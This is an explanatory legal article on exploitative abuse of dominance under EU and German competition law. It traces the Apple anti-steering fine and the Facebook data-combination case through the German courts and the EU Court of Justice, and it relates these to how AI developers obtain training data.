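# Exploitative abuse of dominance and the data practices of frontier AI developers

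## Exploitative abuse and how data came under it

The competition law of the European Union and many other jurisdictions prohibits exploitative abuse of dominance, in which a firm uses its market power to impose unfair prices or terms directly on the people and businesses that depend on it. Most competition cases concern the harm that powerful firms do to their rivals. For decades the authorities brought few exploitation cases, and those were largely about high prices. Since 2019 they have also pursued companies that required people to give up personal data to use a service, and since 2024 they have pursued companies that took publishers' content for artificial intelligence.

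The same complaint could apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models depend on text, images and conversations that other people produced, often under terms those people did not help write.

### Dominance, exploitation and exclusion

A firm holds a dominant position when its market power lets it act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Holding such a position is lawful, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans abusing it. An authority therefore has to define a market and show that the firm dominates it before it can find an abuse, and many complaints fail at that stage.

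Market share is the usual starting point for assessing dominance. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's latest guidelines, dominance is unlikely, though possible, below a share of roughly 40%. Shares are harder to measure for a free service because it has no sales to its users. Scharf (2022), in *Excessive Data Collection as Abuse of Dominance under Art 102 TFEU*, suggests counting time spent, searches made or active users, and then looking at what keeps rivals out: network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join), the difficulty of switching, access to data, and whether people use several services side by side.

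Suppose one company runs the only ferry to an island. If it charges the islanders four times what the crossing costs, it exploits them, and the harm begins when the fare goes up. If it pays the harbour to refuse a berth to a second ferry, it commits an exclusionary abuse by keeping out a rival, and the islanders are harmed later because they have no other ferry to take. The same firm can do both, but an authority that proves exploitation need not also prove exclusion. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, insisted on this in *Apple* (2024), its decision against the App Store's owner. Consumers do not compete in any market, so requiring proof that someone had been shut out would leave conduct that harms only consumers beyond the law's reach.

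### The test for unfair prices

Article 102(a), the first example of abuse listed in the Treaty, covers imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". Because it includes purchase prices, the provision applies to a dominant buyer that underpays its suppliers as well as to a dominant seller that overcharges. A publisher whose articles feed a search engine or an AI model is a supplier.

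The price test comes from *United Brands v Commission* (1978), in which the EU Court of Justice reviewed the Commission's finding that United Brands, which sold Chiquita bananas, charged unfair prices. The Court held that a price can be abusive when it has no reasonable relation to the product's economic value, and it split the inquiry into two steps. The authority first asks whether the difference between the cost incurred and the price charged is excessive. If so, it asks whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. If a ferry operator spends €5 on each passenger and charges €20, the authority must decide whether the €15 margin is excessive and, if so, whether the €20 price is unfair, perhaps because ferries on similar routes charge €8.

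The Commission lost that part of the case. Meershoek (2018) recounts in *Excessive prices in the pharmaceutical sector* that it had relied solely on differences in what customers paid across the Community. In a passage reproduced by the competition lawyer Jean-François Bellis, the Court observed that the Commission had never analysed the company's costs. Meershoek calls the two-step test heavily disputed and, forty years on, still standard. Other methods are also permitted. The Court said in 1978 that others might be devised, and *Sanctioning unfair pricing*, a paper on the recent cases, finds that it has since endorsed alternatives that compare the price with other prices.

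### The test for unfair terms

Case law on terms is thinner, and no single judgment sets out the whole test. *BRT v SABAM* (1974) concerned a Belgian society that managed copyrights for authors and composers and required its members to sign their rights over to it. The Court of Justice held that terms were unfair if they imposed obligations that were not absolutely necessary for the society's legitimate aims and so encroached unfairly on members' freedom. In *Tetra Pak II* (1991), the Commission objected to a packaging company's contracts partly because some obligations were unrelated to what the customer was buying. *Alsatel* (1988) concerned an installer of telephone equipment whose customers had to return to the company for every modification. The Court thought such a clause could be abusive, but the installer was not dominant.

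An authority working from these decisions has to show that the terms are:

1. imposed, meaning that the other side has no effective possibility of refusing them;
2. harmful to the other side or to third parties, including consumers;
3. unrelated to the contract, or unnecessary for any legitimate objective; or
4. disproportionate, if they do serve such an objective, because they go beyond what it strictly requires.

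The last two are alternatives. The Commission, in *Apple*, treats them as a single condition.

Scharf and the Commission differ on how bad terms must be to count as abusive. Scharf, who summarises the law for data cases, writes that terms are abusive only where there is a clear disproportion between what each side gives and gets. He proposes that authorities weigh a clause's legitimate purpose against its exploitative effect as a final step, so a clause that harms users somewhat but benefits them a good deal might survive. The Commission reads the law as requiring only appreciable harm. Few people find the data terms of a popular free service intolerable, since they go on using it, so a case against such terms could easily meet the Commission's threshold but not Scharf's.

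### The Apple music-streaming decision

The fullest recent application of the test is a case about Apple's App Store rules, which did not concern data. Spotify, the music-streaming service, complained about the rules to the Commission in March 2019, when the App Store was the only way for developers to put apps on iPhones. Apple's "anti-steering" rules barred music apps from telling iPhone users, inside the app, that they could subscribe for less elsewhere. Developers also could not add a button leading to their own website or email instructions to users who asked for them in the app. On Android phones, where Google allowed such links for a time, Deezer, another streaming service, took 99.4% of its payments through its own web checkout and 0.6% through Google's billing system.

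The Commission held that Apple imposed the rules, because the contract was non-negotiable and even the biggest streaming services had failed to change it. It also held that the rules harmed iPhone users, some of whom paid more than they needed to, and were not necessary for Apple's legitimate aims. Apple's contract was with developers, but the harm that counted fell on listeners. An authority could make the same argument about a platform's contract with one group that reduces another group's privacy.

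Apple's defence included most of the arguments that a data company would want to make. Apple argued that unfair terms had to be manifestly worse than those found in a competitive market, that the Commission therefore had to compare its terms with those of non-dominant firms, and that the Commission had to prove a causal link between Apple's dominance and the terms. The Commission rejected all three arguments. It held that the power to impose terms on partners who cannot go elsewhere establishes the link, whether or not smaller firms use similar terms. It relied on *Atlantic Container Line* (2003), where the EU's General Court held that conduct can be abusive even if it is standard practice in a sector. The same reasoning would defeat the most common excuse for collecting a lot of data, which is that other companies do it too.

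The Commission's other main authority, *Continental Can* (1973), is weaker. The Court of Justice called causality "of no consequence" in that case, but it was discussing a firm that strengthened its dominance, not one that overcharged its customers. The Commission also had to argue that a line in *United Brands*, repeated in a 2008 judgment, about benefits that a firm would not have reaped under effective competition applies only to price cases. The dispute over causation predates *Apple* and is central to Germany's case against Facebook.

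On 4 March 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1,840,984,000. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 4 March 2024* (2024), its ordinary method of calculation yielded €40,984,000, and it added the remaining €1.8 billion as a lump sum for deterrence. Apple sued in the General Court on 16 May 2024, in Case T-260/24. The notice of the action, the Official Journal's *Apple and Apple Distribution International v Commission* (2024), lists five grounds, among them errors in defining the market and in finding the rules abusive. Reports up to September 2026 mention no judgment, so the Commission's version of the unfair-terms test still lacks the General Court's approval. (The same court's ruling of July 2026 on Apple's status as a gatekeeper, a platform company with special duties under the Digital Markets Act, is a separate matter.)

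### Why authorities kept away from exploitation

Before Apple's case, the Commission's exploitation cases consisted largely of a few about excessive prices, especially in pharmaceuticals, according to *Anti steering Apple faces the music*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes. Excessive pricing was long a "taboo" in EU policy, according to *Sanctioning unfair pricing*, and the OECD's *Excessive Prices* (2011) ranked it among the most controversial theories of harm in the field.

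*Excessive Prices within EU Competition Law* (2011) traces this to two concerns, that excessive prices may correct themselves and that intervention may do no good. High prices attract competitors who can undercut them, so the problem may disappear if an authority waits, while stepping in may remove the incentive to enter the market. An authority that intervenes must also decide what the price should have been. Competition authorities lack the staff and cost figures of a utility regulator, and *United Brands* had shown them that a court could reject a case built without such figures. American antitrust law goes further and has no rule against exploitation.

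The Commission's guidance, like its caseload, has focused on exclusionary abuses. Its 2009 paper on enforcement priorities dealt with them, as Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025) note in *EC Draft Guidelines on Art 102*. So do its first full guidelines on Article 102, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on 3 September 2026. The Commission has said only that guidance on exploitation may come later. Meanwhile, exploitation cases have multiplied, and JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance* reports a shift towards exploitation in digital markets that is strongest in the EU.

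The old argument for waiting is also weaker where the firm takes data. A newcomer can win people over much more easily by advertising a lower fare than by advertising that it collects less data about them, because, as Scharf notes, most users accept terms without reading them and part with data readily despite saying that they care about privacy. The data already collected may also help the incumbent keep its lead.

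### How a free service can exploit its users

Authorities first had to accept that a free service can have a market. Germany's Federal Cartel Office said in 2008 that a free service could not count as a market service because a market presupposes payment, and a federal court in California had dismissed a complaint against Google on similar grounds in 2007. By 2014, when the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, it analysed markets for free messaging and social networking without questioning whether they existed. Germany established by statute in 2017 that a free service can have a market.

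The economic reason, according to Scharf, is that a platform serving two groups, such as users and advertisers, often charges one of them nothing because its presence attracts the other. Zero is a price the company chose, and it earns the money back elsewhere with what the users hand over. If the ferry carried everyone free but copied each passenger's address book, the passengers would still be giving something in return, and those who objected would still have no other way to reach the island.

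Lawyers have tried to fit this into Article 102(a) in two ways. One is to treat data as the price. Gebicka and Heinemann argued in 2014 that an undue increase in the use of personal data may well be compared to an excessive price. On that view, a company that starts demanding more data for the same service has raised its price. Scharf rejects the equation. Users often do not notice that they are giving up data in exchange for a service. Data has no face value, and people differ widely in how much they mind giving it up. The *United Brands* test is also hard to apply, because its first step subtracts cost from price, and the cost of running a social network cannot be subtracted from a browsing history.

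The other way is to treat the data clause as a contract term, as the Federal Cartel Office did against Facebook. The authority can then ask whether the company needs this much data to provide and finance the service, without having to value the data. Scharf's example is a social network that personalises its pages using what people do on the network itself. Tracking them on other websites might improve the targeting, but the network could probably do without it. He suggests that a careful platform should offer a version that collects less data, possibly for a fee.

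The term route still requires deciding what profit margin is fair, although the company now has to explain why it needs the data. Scharf concedes that a platform may collect the data it needs to run the service and earn an appropriate profit margin, and that the line between this and excessive collection is hard to draw in practice.

### The data-protection rules behind the cases

In Europe, the question of whether a company needed certain data soon leads to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A company must have one of six legal bases to use such information. One is performing a contract, which covers only the data the contract requires, such as the address an online shop needs to deliver a parcel. The disputes in later cases mostly concern two others.

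Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Consent is suspect if the company required it for a service that did not need the data.

A company that relies on legitimate interests does not need the person's permission. It must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The person can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, it must always stop when the person objects.

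A company that relies on consent can't use a user's data until the user agrees, but one that relies on legitimate interests can use it unless the user finds and submits the objection form. Most people do nothing, so the choice between these legal bases largely determines how much data the company gets.

National data-protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, while fines for abuse of dominance can reach 10%. Both bodies of law are concerned with necessity and free choice, but the GDPR applies to businesses of any size, while Article 102 applies only to dominant ones.

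### Where AI developers get their data

Developers of language models use data at several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of material, mostly gathered from the web, and the developer stores the result as billions of numerical weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data, such as examples of good answers or conversations that people have rated. Grounding involves no training. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves current web pages and gives them to the model to base its answer on. A developer can quickly stop grounding on a newspaper's articles, but it has no comparably easy way to remove them from a model that has already trained on them.

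Much of the material comes from crawling, in which a program automatically fetches web pages in bulk. Website owners can post a file, robots.txt, naming the crawlers they want to keep out, but compliance is voluntary. In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and instructions for blocking it. The site and the developer usually have no contract, so it is hard to say that the developer "imposed" terms. That changes if the developer also runs the search engine that sends the site its readers, because a site that refuses crawling may then lose its search traffic.

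Developers also buy licences. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023 and with the German publisher Axel Springer that December, and Google agreed in February 2024 to pay for access to posts on the discussion site Reddit. An authority judging what a developer should have paid for content it took for free would probably start with these deals as comparators in the *United Brands* sense.

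Some developers own platforms that already hold a great deal of material people uploaded for other reasons. Meta has Facebook and Instagram, Google has YouTube, and xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025. Users of these platforms agreed to terms that let the company store and display what they posted, in many cases years before anyone thought of training a chatbot on it. Leaving would mean giving up their contacts and their archive.

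The last source is people's conversations with chatbots, which developers can use for fine-tuning and which may include medical worries, draft contracts or quarrels with a spouse. Since April 2023 OpenAI has let ChatGPT users turn off training on their chats, but it was on by default. It was off by default for business customers, who can bargain and have lawyers to read the contract.

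## Germany's Facebook decision and the dispute over coercion

Private users of a social network, like those of a chatbot, cannot bargain over its terms. In March 2016 Germany's Federal Cartel Office, the Bundeskartellamt, opened a case about the terms Facebook (now Meta) set for private users, and in February 2019 it prohibited some of those terms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *German FCO's landmark Facebook decision suspended on appeal* (2019), no European competition authority had previously found that terms in breach of data-protection principles could be an abuse of dominance. Two German courts then took opposite views of the decision, disagreeing about whether Facebook coerced anyone by offering a free service on terms that many people disliked, and whether its market power had anything to do with those terms.

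### What users had to accept

To open a Facebook account, a person had to accept terms of service that incorporated a data policy and a cookie policy. These policies allowed Facebook to collect data about the person's activity on the group's other services, chiefly Instagram and WhatsApp, and on other companies' websites and apps. Facebook could then link this data to the person's account, and anyone who objected could not use Facebook.

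Facebook collected the information from other companies' sites through "Facebook Business Tools", free software that businesses build into their own pages. These include the visible Like and Share buttons, as well as tools that let visitors log in with a Facebook account or help the business analyse its traffic. In a background paper on its decision, the Bundeskartellamt (2019) explained that a page with such a tool sent data to Facebook as soon as a visitor opened the page. The terms let Facebook use the data even if the visitor had set the browser to block tracking. If an online pharmacy had a Like button, Facebook could learn that someone had visited and add this to a profile that already held the person's name and friends. The buttons and the login were used millions of times across German sites and apps.

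The Bundeskartellamt's case concerned only Facebook's practice of combining data from elsewhere, which lawyers came to call "off-Facebook" data, with users' Facebook accounts. The authority did not object to Facebook's use of data about what people did on Facebook itself. It accepted that a network funded by advertising has to process a good deal of personal data and that users expect this, but it left open whether the terms allowing this might also break data-protection law. It did not examine what WhatsApp and Instagram collected for their own purposes.

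Privacy regulators and consumer groups had already challenged Facebook's terms, with little success. *Data Exploiting as an abuse of dominance*, a critique by the law firm Hausfeld, recalls the outcry in Germany when Facebook in effect ignored an appeal court's ruling that its terms had to comply with data-protection law. The penalties then available gave the company little reason to change. Competition law allowed heavier penalties, and Hausfeld attributes the antitrust case partly to political pressure to use them.

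### A German market and its dominant firm

To assess dominance, the Bundeskartellamt defined the market as social networks for private users in Germany, according to its official summary of the decision, *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB* (2019). It chose a national market because Germans mostly used Facebook to keep in touch with people in their own country. It excluded LinkedIn and Xing, which serve professional purposes, and messaging services such as WhatsApp. It also excluded YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter, Pinterest and Instagram, reasoning that people used them for different things. Google had by then given up on its social network, Google+, so the market contained Facebook and a few small German providers.

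Facebook's share was above 50% of registered users, above 80% of monthly active users and above 95% of daily active users. The authority gave most weight to the daily figure because a social network's success depends on intensive use, and unused accounts are a poor measure of competition. About 23 million people in Germany used Facebook daily and 32 million monthly.

The authority's finding of dominance didn't depend much on how it defined the market, although leaving out Instagram looks suspiciously narrow. The authority said that if the market had included YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter, WhatsApp and Instagram, Facebook's group, which owned the last two, would still have been far above the 40% share at which German law presumes dominance. The Düsseldorf court attacked nearly everything else in the decision but did not criticise this finding, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb observed.

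Users stayed because the people they wanted to reach were on Facebook. Even a better site was useless to someone whose friends had not moved. StudiVZ and SchülerVZ, the German market leaders before Facebook arrived, lost their users, and their operator became insolvent in 2017. Another German network, Lokalisten, closed in 2016. The Bundeskartellamt inferred that the market was tipping towards monopoly. Economists describe users in this position as having a poor outside option, meaning a poor alternative if they refuse the deal, which makes them easier to coerce.

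### How a privacy breach became an abuse

The Bundeskartellamt could challenge Facebook's terms under two provisions of the German competition act. Section 19(2) no. 2 covers prices and business terms and requires comparing them with those that would very probably arise under effective competition. Section 19(1) is a general clause that prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The Bundeskartellamt chose the general clause. Facebook fiercely opposed this choice, according to the Competition Law Association. Under the general clause, the authority did not have to work out what terms a competitive social network would have set, which was hard because hardly any competing networks were left. The Düsseldorf court later asked for this comparison.

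Two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gave the general clause its content. *VBL-Gegenwert* (2013) concerned payments that a pension institution for public employees demanded from employers who left. The court held that using unlawful standard terms can be an abuse, particularly if their use reflects the firm's market power. *Pechstein* (2016) concerned a speed skater who had to agree to private arbitration in order to compete. The court held that when one party can effectively dictate a contract, judges must use general clauses such as section 19 to protect the other party's constitutional rights, and must balance the interests of both sides.

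The Bundeskartellamt extended this to data. Data-protection law also protects individuals against more powerful organisations, and in Germany it rests on a constitutional right to informational self-determination, the right to decide what happens to one's own data. The authority concluded that it could use the GDPR to judge whether a dominant firm's data terms were appropriate.

It then went through the legal bases on which Facebook might have relied:

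- Consent failed because people gave it only to get the account, and a dominant network left them no comparable place to go.
- Contractual necessity failed because Facebook had written the contract. If a company could make data necessary just by designing a more personalised product, it could justify any collection at all. The data from the network itself were also enough to personalise the service and sell advertising.
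- Legitimate interests failed because users' interests weighed more, partly since users could not prevent the processing.

The breach still had to be connected to market power. The authority did not think it had to prove that only a dominant firm could have behaved this way, and it relied on two looser links. The first, which it called normative causality, was that dominance affected the legal assessment itself, because it was one reason the consent was not free. The second, causality by outcome, was that the extra data gave Facebook an unlawful lead over its rivals and raised barriers to entry, which protected its position.

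The Bundeskartellamt saw the harm to users as a loss of control, though none had lost money. In its view, people could not tell which data from which sources ended up in their profiles, and could not have stopped this even if they had known.

Hausfeld objects that these points conflict, because Facebook cannot have forced users to accept tracking they did not know about. It adds that people also sign small companies' terms without reading them. The objection is a good one for users who never noticed the tracking, but it is weaker for the rest. The authority found that German users generally considered data terms important and understood what handing over data implied, and someone who roughly understands the tracking can still have no way to refuse it. Hausfeld also thinks the authority undervalued the benefits to users, since better targeting may mean fewer and more useful advertisements.

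### The order, and why it had no fine

The Bundeskartellamt ordered Facebook to stop combining the data without voluntary consent, and it defined "voluntary" to mean that a person who refuses can still use Facebook. Facebook also needed consent to collect data from other companies' sites. It had four months to submit a plan and twelve months to carry it out. It could continue without consent only if it substantially restricted the processing, for example by anonymising the data or storing them for less time.

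The authority relied on German law alone, although it said it could in general have brought the case under Article 102. It explained that only Germany's highest court had established that an authority may consider constitutional and other legal principles, here data protection, when judging abuse. Hausfeld notes that the authority applied Article 102 in most of its abuse cases, and considers the reasoning rather shaky without the two German judgments. Relying on German law also made the decision a poor precedent elsewhere. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said she would study it but did not think it could serve as a template.

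The authority did not fine Facebook because it ran the case as an administrative proceeding, as it often does with abuse of dominance. These proceedings aim to change a company's future conduct, and the authority thought them particularly suitable for complex cases. It reserves fines mainly for repeated abuses or those with a high potential for harm. If Facebook had disobeyed the order, it could have faced a fine, or periodic penalties of up to €10 million each.

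In July 2019 the authority closed an investigation into Amazon's business terms after Amazon agreed to change them. In its case summary, the authority cited the Facebook decision for the view that terms are exploitative when they no longer balance the interests of both sides.

### The Düsseldorf court's objections

Facebook appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which suspended the order at Facebook's request on 26 August 2019 while the appeal was pending. In a long and scathing preliminary ruling, the court expressed serious doubts that the order was lawful. *Facebook and the Bundeskartellamt's Winter of Discontent* (Colangelo, 2019) explains the court's argument in detail and welcomes it.

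The court began from the premise that users agree freely. In its view, Facebook had not used pressure or exploited anyone's weakness of will, and users knew about the processing. Each user only had to weigh, according to their own preferences, the benefits of a free, advertising-funded network against the consequences of giving up the extra data. As evidence that refusing was a real option, the court pointed out that about 50 million people in Germany did not use Facebook.

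That figure is weak evidence of how free Facebook's users are to refuse its terms. It shows that a person can live without Facebook, which nobody disputed, but not how hard leaving would be for someone whose relatives and sports club arrange everything there.

The court also thought that giving up data did not make users poorer. Someone who pays €10 no longer has it, but a user can give the same data to any number of other companies, including Facebook's competitors. This is a real difference between data and money, but it does not resolve the complaint about control, because a user who minds Facebook knowing about a visit to a pharmacy is not helped by being able to share that information with another company.

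The court's main objection concerned causation. It thought the authority was discussing a data-protection problem, not a competition problem. A dominant firm has a special responsibility not to damage competition, but breaking another law is not automatically an abuse of dominance. To show exploitation, the authority had to prove that Facebook could not have imposed these terms under effective competition, but it had made no meaningful findings about what terms competition would have produced. Other companies used similar terms. The court considered a looser causal link, in which the conduct merely strengthens a dominant position, suited to exclusionary abuses because these alter the structure of the market.

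In the example of the ferry that copies its passengers' address books, the question under strict causation is whether the operator could have done so if there had been a second ferry. If bus companies on competitive routes also copy address books, the answer is probably yes, and there is no abuse however much the passengers dislike it. Under causation by outcome, the question is whether copying by the only ferry leaves passengers worse off than they would be with competition, and whether the addresses help keep a second ferry out of the market.

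EU law gave the Düsseldorf court some support but did not settle whether a causal link is necessary. Colangelo points out that two 1970s judgments, including *Continental Can*, suggest that it is not, while the EU Court of Justice held in *Tetra Pak II* (1996) that Article 102 presupposes one.

Finally, the court rejected the claim that Facebook's extra data kept out rivals. Google+ arguably had access to comparable amounts of data and still failed to attract enough users. This is a fair point against the theory that data alone wins the market, but it is hard to reconcile with the court's view that users were free to leave. Google most likely failed to draw people away from Facebook because they could not easily leave the network their friends used.

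The court's criticism of the remedy is harder to answer. According to translated extracts in CRonline's *Düsseldorf Court of Appeal Revokes Antitrust Authority's Data Processing Prohibition for Facebook*, the judges noted that the order still allowed Facebook to combine data from users who consented. If combining data shuts out rivals, it does so whether or not users agreed. Requiring consent can remedy exploitation but not, by itself, exclusion, so the order made sense only if the exploitation theory was correct.

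### The Federal Court of Justice changes the theory

On 23 June 2020 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the suspension. It agreed with the Bundeskartellamt that Facebook had probably committed an abuse, but for a different reason. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the decisive question was whether users had a choice, not whether the processing complied with the GDPR.

The court called the harm an "imposed extension of services" (*aufgedrängte Leistungserweiterung*). It treated Facebook as bundling two things. One was the social network, personalised with data on what people did there, which were enough to run and finance it. The other was a more heavily personalised experience that drew on people's activity elsewhere. Users who wanted only the network had to accept the extension as well, and give up more data for it.

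The court then argued that competition would probably have given users a choice. In the Bundeskartellamt's survey, a significant number of users said they would rather not provide off-Facebook data, and many said they would even prefer to pay money. In a competitive market, a network that needed as many users as possible to attract advertisers would have had a reason to cater for them. Facebook offered no such choice, which suggested that it could ignore what these users wanted.

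This supplied the comparison with a competitive market that the Düsseldorf judges had missed, but the evidence was thin. It came from a survey, and people may not act as they say they would. No rival network existed to show whether offering the choice would be profitable. Under the theory, however, it is enough that a sizeable minority of users wants less tracking and that a competitive firm would have found that minority worth serving.

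On causation, the court rejected the strict test. It was sufficient that the terms gave users a worse result than competition would have given them and at the same time impeded competition. The data made Facebook more attractive to advertisers, rivals without such data would find it harder to sell advertising and so to finance a network, and this raised the barriers to entry further. It did not matter whether Facebook also dominated advertising, since the effects need not occur in the dominated market. Nor did it help Facebook that other companies had similar terms. When a firm is this dominant, one would expect others to imitate it, so their terms are no guide to what competition would produce. (The European Commission rejected a similar defence from Apple in 2024.)

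This version of causation by outcome is limited because the court tied the exploitation of users to the harm to competitors and relied on both. A dominant firm that imposed bad data terms without gaining an advantage over rivals might therefore escape liability, at least in Germany.

The court returned to data protection when it weighed each side's interests. It described Facebook as a forum that many people depend on to exchange views and take part in public debate, so users' ability to stay away was no defence. Constitutional rights, including informational self-determination, may indirectly bind a private company in that position. The court also found that Facebook had not shown a legitimate interest sufficient to justify the processing. It left open whether clicking "accept" counted as valid consent under the GDPR.

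| | Bundeskartellamt, 2019 | Düsseldorf court, 2019 | Federal Court of Justice, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | Loss of control over their data | None, since they accept the terms freely | No choice of a service with less personalisation and less data |
| Role of the GDPR | Yardstick for whether the terms are abusive | A breach is not in itself an abuse | One factor in weighing interests |
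| Link to market power | Dominance undermines consent, and the data strengthen dominance | Strict: the terms must have been impossible under competition | By outcome: users do worse than under competition, and rivals are impeded |
| Harm to rivals | Extra data raise barriers to entry | Not shown | Extra data give an advantage in advertising and raise barriers to entry |

### How the case ended

The 2020 ruling decided only whether Facebook had to obey the order while its appeal was pending. The appeal itself went back to the Düsseldorf court, which soon granted Facebook another form of temporary relief, and the Bundeskartellamt challenged that too. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The German Facebook antitrust case* (2021) describes an unexpected intervention by the German parliament at this point. While parliament was adopting section 19a, which set new rules for the largest digital companies,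 its committees added a clause sending all disputes about orders under that section directly to the Federal Court of Justice, bypassing Düsseldorf. The second round of interim proceedings ended without a ruling when Facebook withdrew.

On 24 March 2021 the Düsseldorf court suspended the main case and referred questions about the GDPR to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 July 2023 that a competition authority may interpret the regulation when it assesses an abuse. Meanwhile the authority was negotiating with Meta. On 10 October 2024 it closed the case, and Meta withdrew its appeal. The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists six measures that Meta had taken or agreed to take:

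1. Meta introduced an Accounts Centre, in which users decide whether to connect services such as Facebook and Instagram. Those who keep them separate can use each without a significant loss of quality.
2. It added cookie settings to Facebook and Instagram, in which users decide whether Meta may combine their data with what it collects from other companies' sites and apps.
3. It made an exception for Facebook Login. People who refuse the combination can still use their Facebook account to log in elsewhere, which previously required them to allow all of it.
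4. It shows prominent notices to users who had agreed to the combination in the past, with links to the new options.
5. It put a short explanation of these options, also with links, at the beginning of its data policy.
6. It limited what it does for security. Meta still combines usage data for this purpose whatever the user chooses, but only temporarily and for a standard period that it fixes in advance.

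Users gained the choice that the Federal Court of Justice had said they lacked. Those who had already agreed, however, apparently have to follow a link and change a setting to benefit from it. The Bundeskartellamt judged in *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*, an overview of its work on the company, that the Accounts Centre allowed a "largely free and informed" decision, though its details could be improved.

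The authority closed the case at its discretion because the package was good enough, which did not mean that every competition concern had been resolved. It made no finding on whether Meta complied with other laws, including Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts gatekeepers from combining data across services. It left data-protection authorities to judge whether consent was free and whether Meta collected too much data within each service, and it noted that consumer law might apply to how Meta designs the choices it gives users. It also took no position on Meta's newer offer, under which users either pay for an ad-free version or consent to tracking.

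Because Meta withdrew its appeal, the 2019 decision is final, and no German court ever gave a final judgment on whether it was right. The Federal Court of Justice's theory of the missing choice remains the most authoritative German statement on the point, but the court adopted it in interim proceedings.

The case lasted eight years and seven months, with almost three years of investigation followed by more than five and a half years of litigation and negotiation. The order's twelve-month deadline would have expired in February 2020, but Meta introduced the Accounts Centre only in 2023 and was still carrying out the last measures when the case closed.

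## What the EU Court of Justice allowed and the limits it set

The most authoritative ruling in the Facebook case is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21). The Court's Grand Chamber, a formation of fifteen judges, decided it on 4 July 2023. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, an entry in the case-law collection of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), gives the Court's answers in full.

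A national court that is unsure what EU law means can ask the Court of Justice, which interprets the law and leaves the national court to apply it. The Court therefore did not decide whether Facebook had committed an abuse, and it left many points for the Düsseldorf court to verify. The Düsseldorf court never verified them because Meta later withdrew its appeal.

The Düsseldorf judges asked whether a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR, and whether it may do so while the responsible data-protection authority is investigating the same terms. They also asked which legal bases could justify Facebook's use of data from outside the network, and whether consent given to a dominant firm can be free. They did not ask what makes terms unfair or whether an abuse must result from dominance, although German courts had disagreed about the latter.

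### A GDPR breach as a "vital clue"

When a company operates across the EU, the data-protection authority in the country of its main establishment leads enforcement of the GDPR. For Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, so it was doubtful whether a German competition authority could rule on Meta's compliance.

The Court held that nothing in the GDPR prevents a competition authority from finding a GDPR breach, provided the finding is necessary to establish an abuse of dominance. An authority that notes a breach only for this purpose, and then orders a remedy under competition law, does not take over the enforcement of the GDPR (paragraph 49). The Court added that access to personal data has become a significant parameter of competition in the digital economy, so ignoring the data-protection rules could undermine competition law (paragraph 51).

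Under paragraph 47, a firm's compliance or breach can in some cases be "a vital clue among the relevant circumstances of the case". It can help an authority decide whether the firm departed from normal competition and how the practice affects the market or consumers. The phrase comes from Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advised the Court before it ruled and whose opinion Courthouse News reported in September 2022.

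The EU Court's approach gives a GDPR breach less weight than it had in Germany, because an authority must still examine all the circumstances. Brook and Eben (2023) point out in *Another Missed Opportunity?* that the Bundeskartellamt and the Düsseldorf court read German case law as making it unnecessary to weigh competitive interests any further once the terms broke the GDPR.

Complying with the GDPR does not protect a dominant firm from a finding of abuse either. Rantos relied on *AstraZeneca* (2012), in which a drug company had misled patent offices to extend its protection. The Court held that conduct can breach Article 102 even if it complies with other legislation. An AI developer with a sound legal basis for its data use could therefore still face an abuse case, though the authority would need evidence of unfairness other than a GDPR breach.

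### The duty to consult

EU law has no specific rules on how competition and data-protection authorities should work together. The Court derived some from the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires national authorities to help each other carry out EU law. According to paragraphs 56 to 59, a competition authority that wants to examine compliance with the GDPR must proceed as follows:

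1. It checks whether a competent data-protection authority, or the Court itself, has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, but it may draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. It consults the data-protection authority if it is unsure how far an earlier ruling reaches, or if that authority is investigating the conduct. It must also do so if nobody is investigating but it believes that the conduct breaches the GDPR. The consultation may show that it has to wait for a decision.
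3. The data-protection authority replies within a reasonable time. It supplies what it knows, or says whether it intends to open the procedure for reaching a joint decision with its counterparts.
4. The competition authority may continue if it receives no reply within a reasonable time, or if the data-protection authorities do not object.

The Court set no fixed deadline, so an authority that gets no reply from its counterpart has to judge for itself when it may proceed.

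The Court thought the Bundeskartellamt had apparently met these requirements. In October and November 2018, the Bundeskartellamt contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data-protection authorities, which confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and raised no objection.

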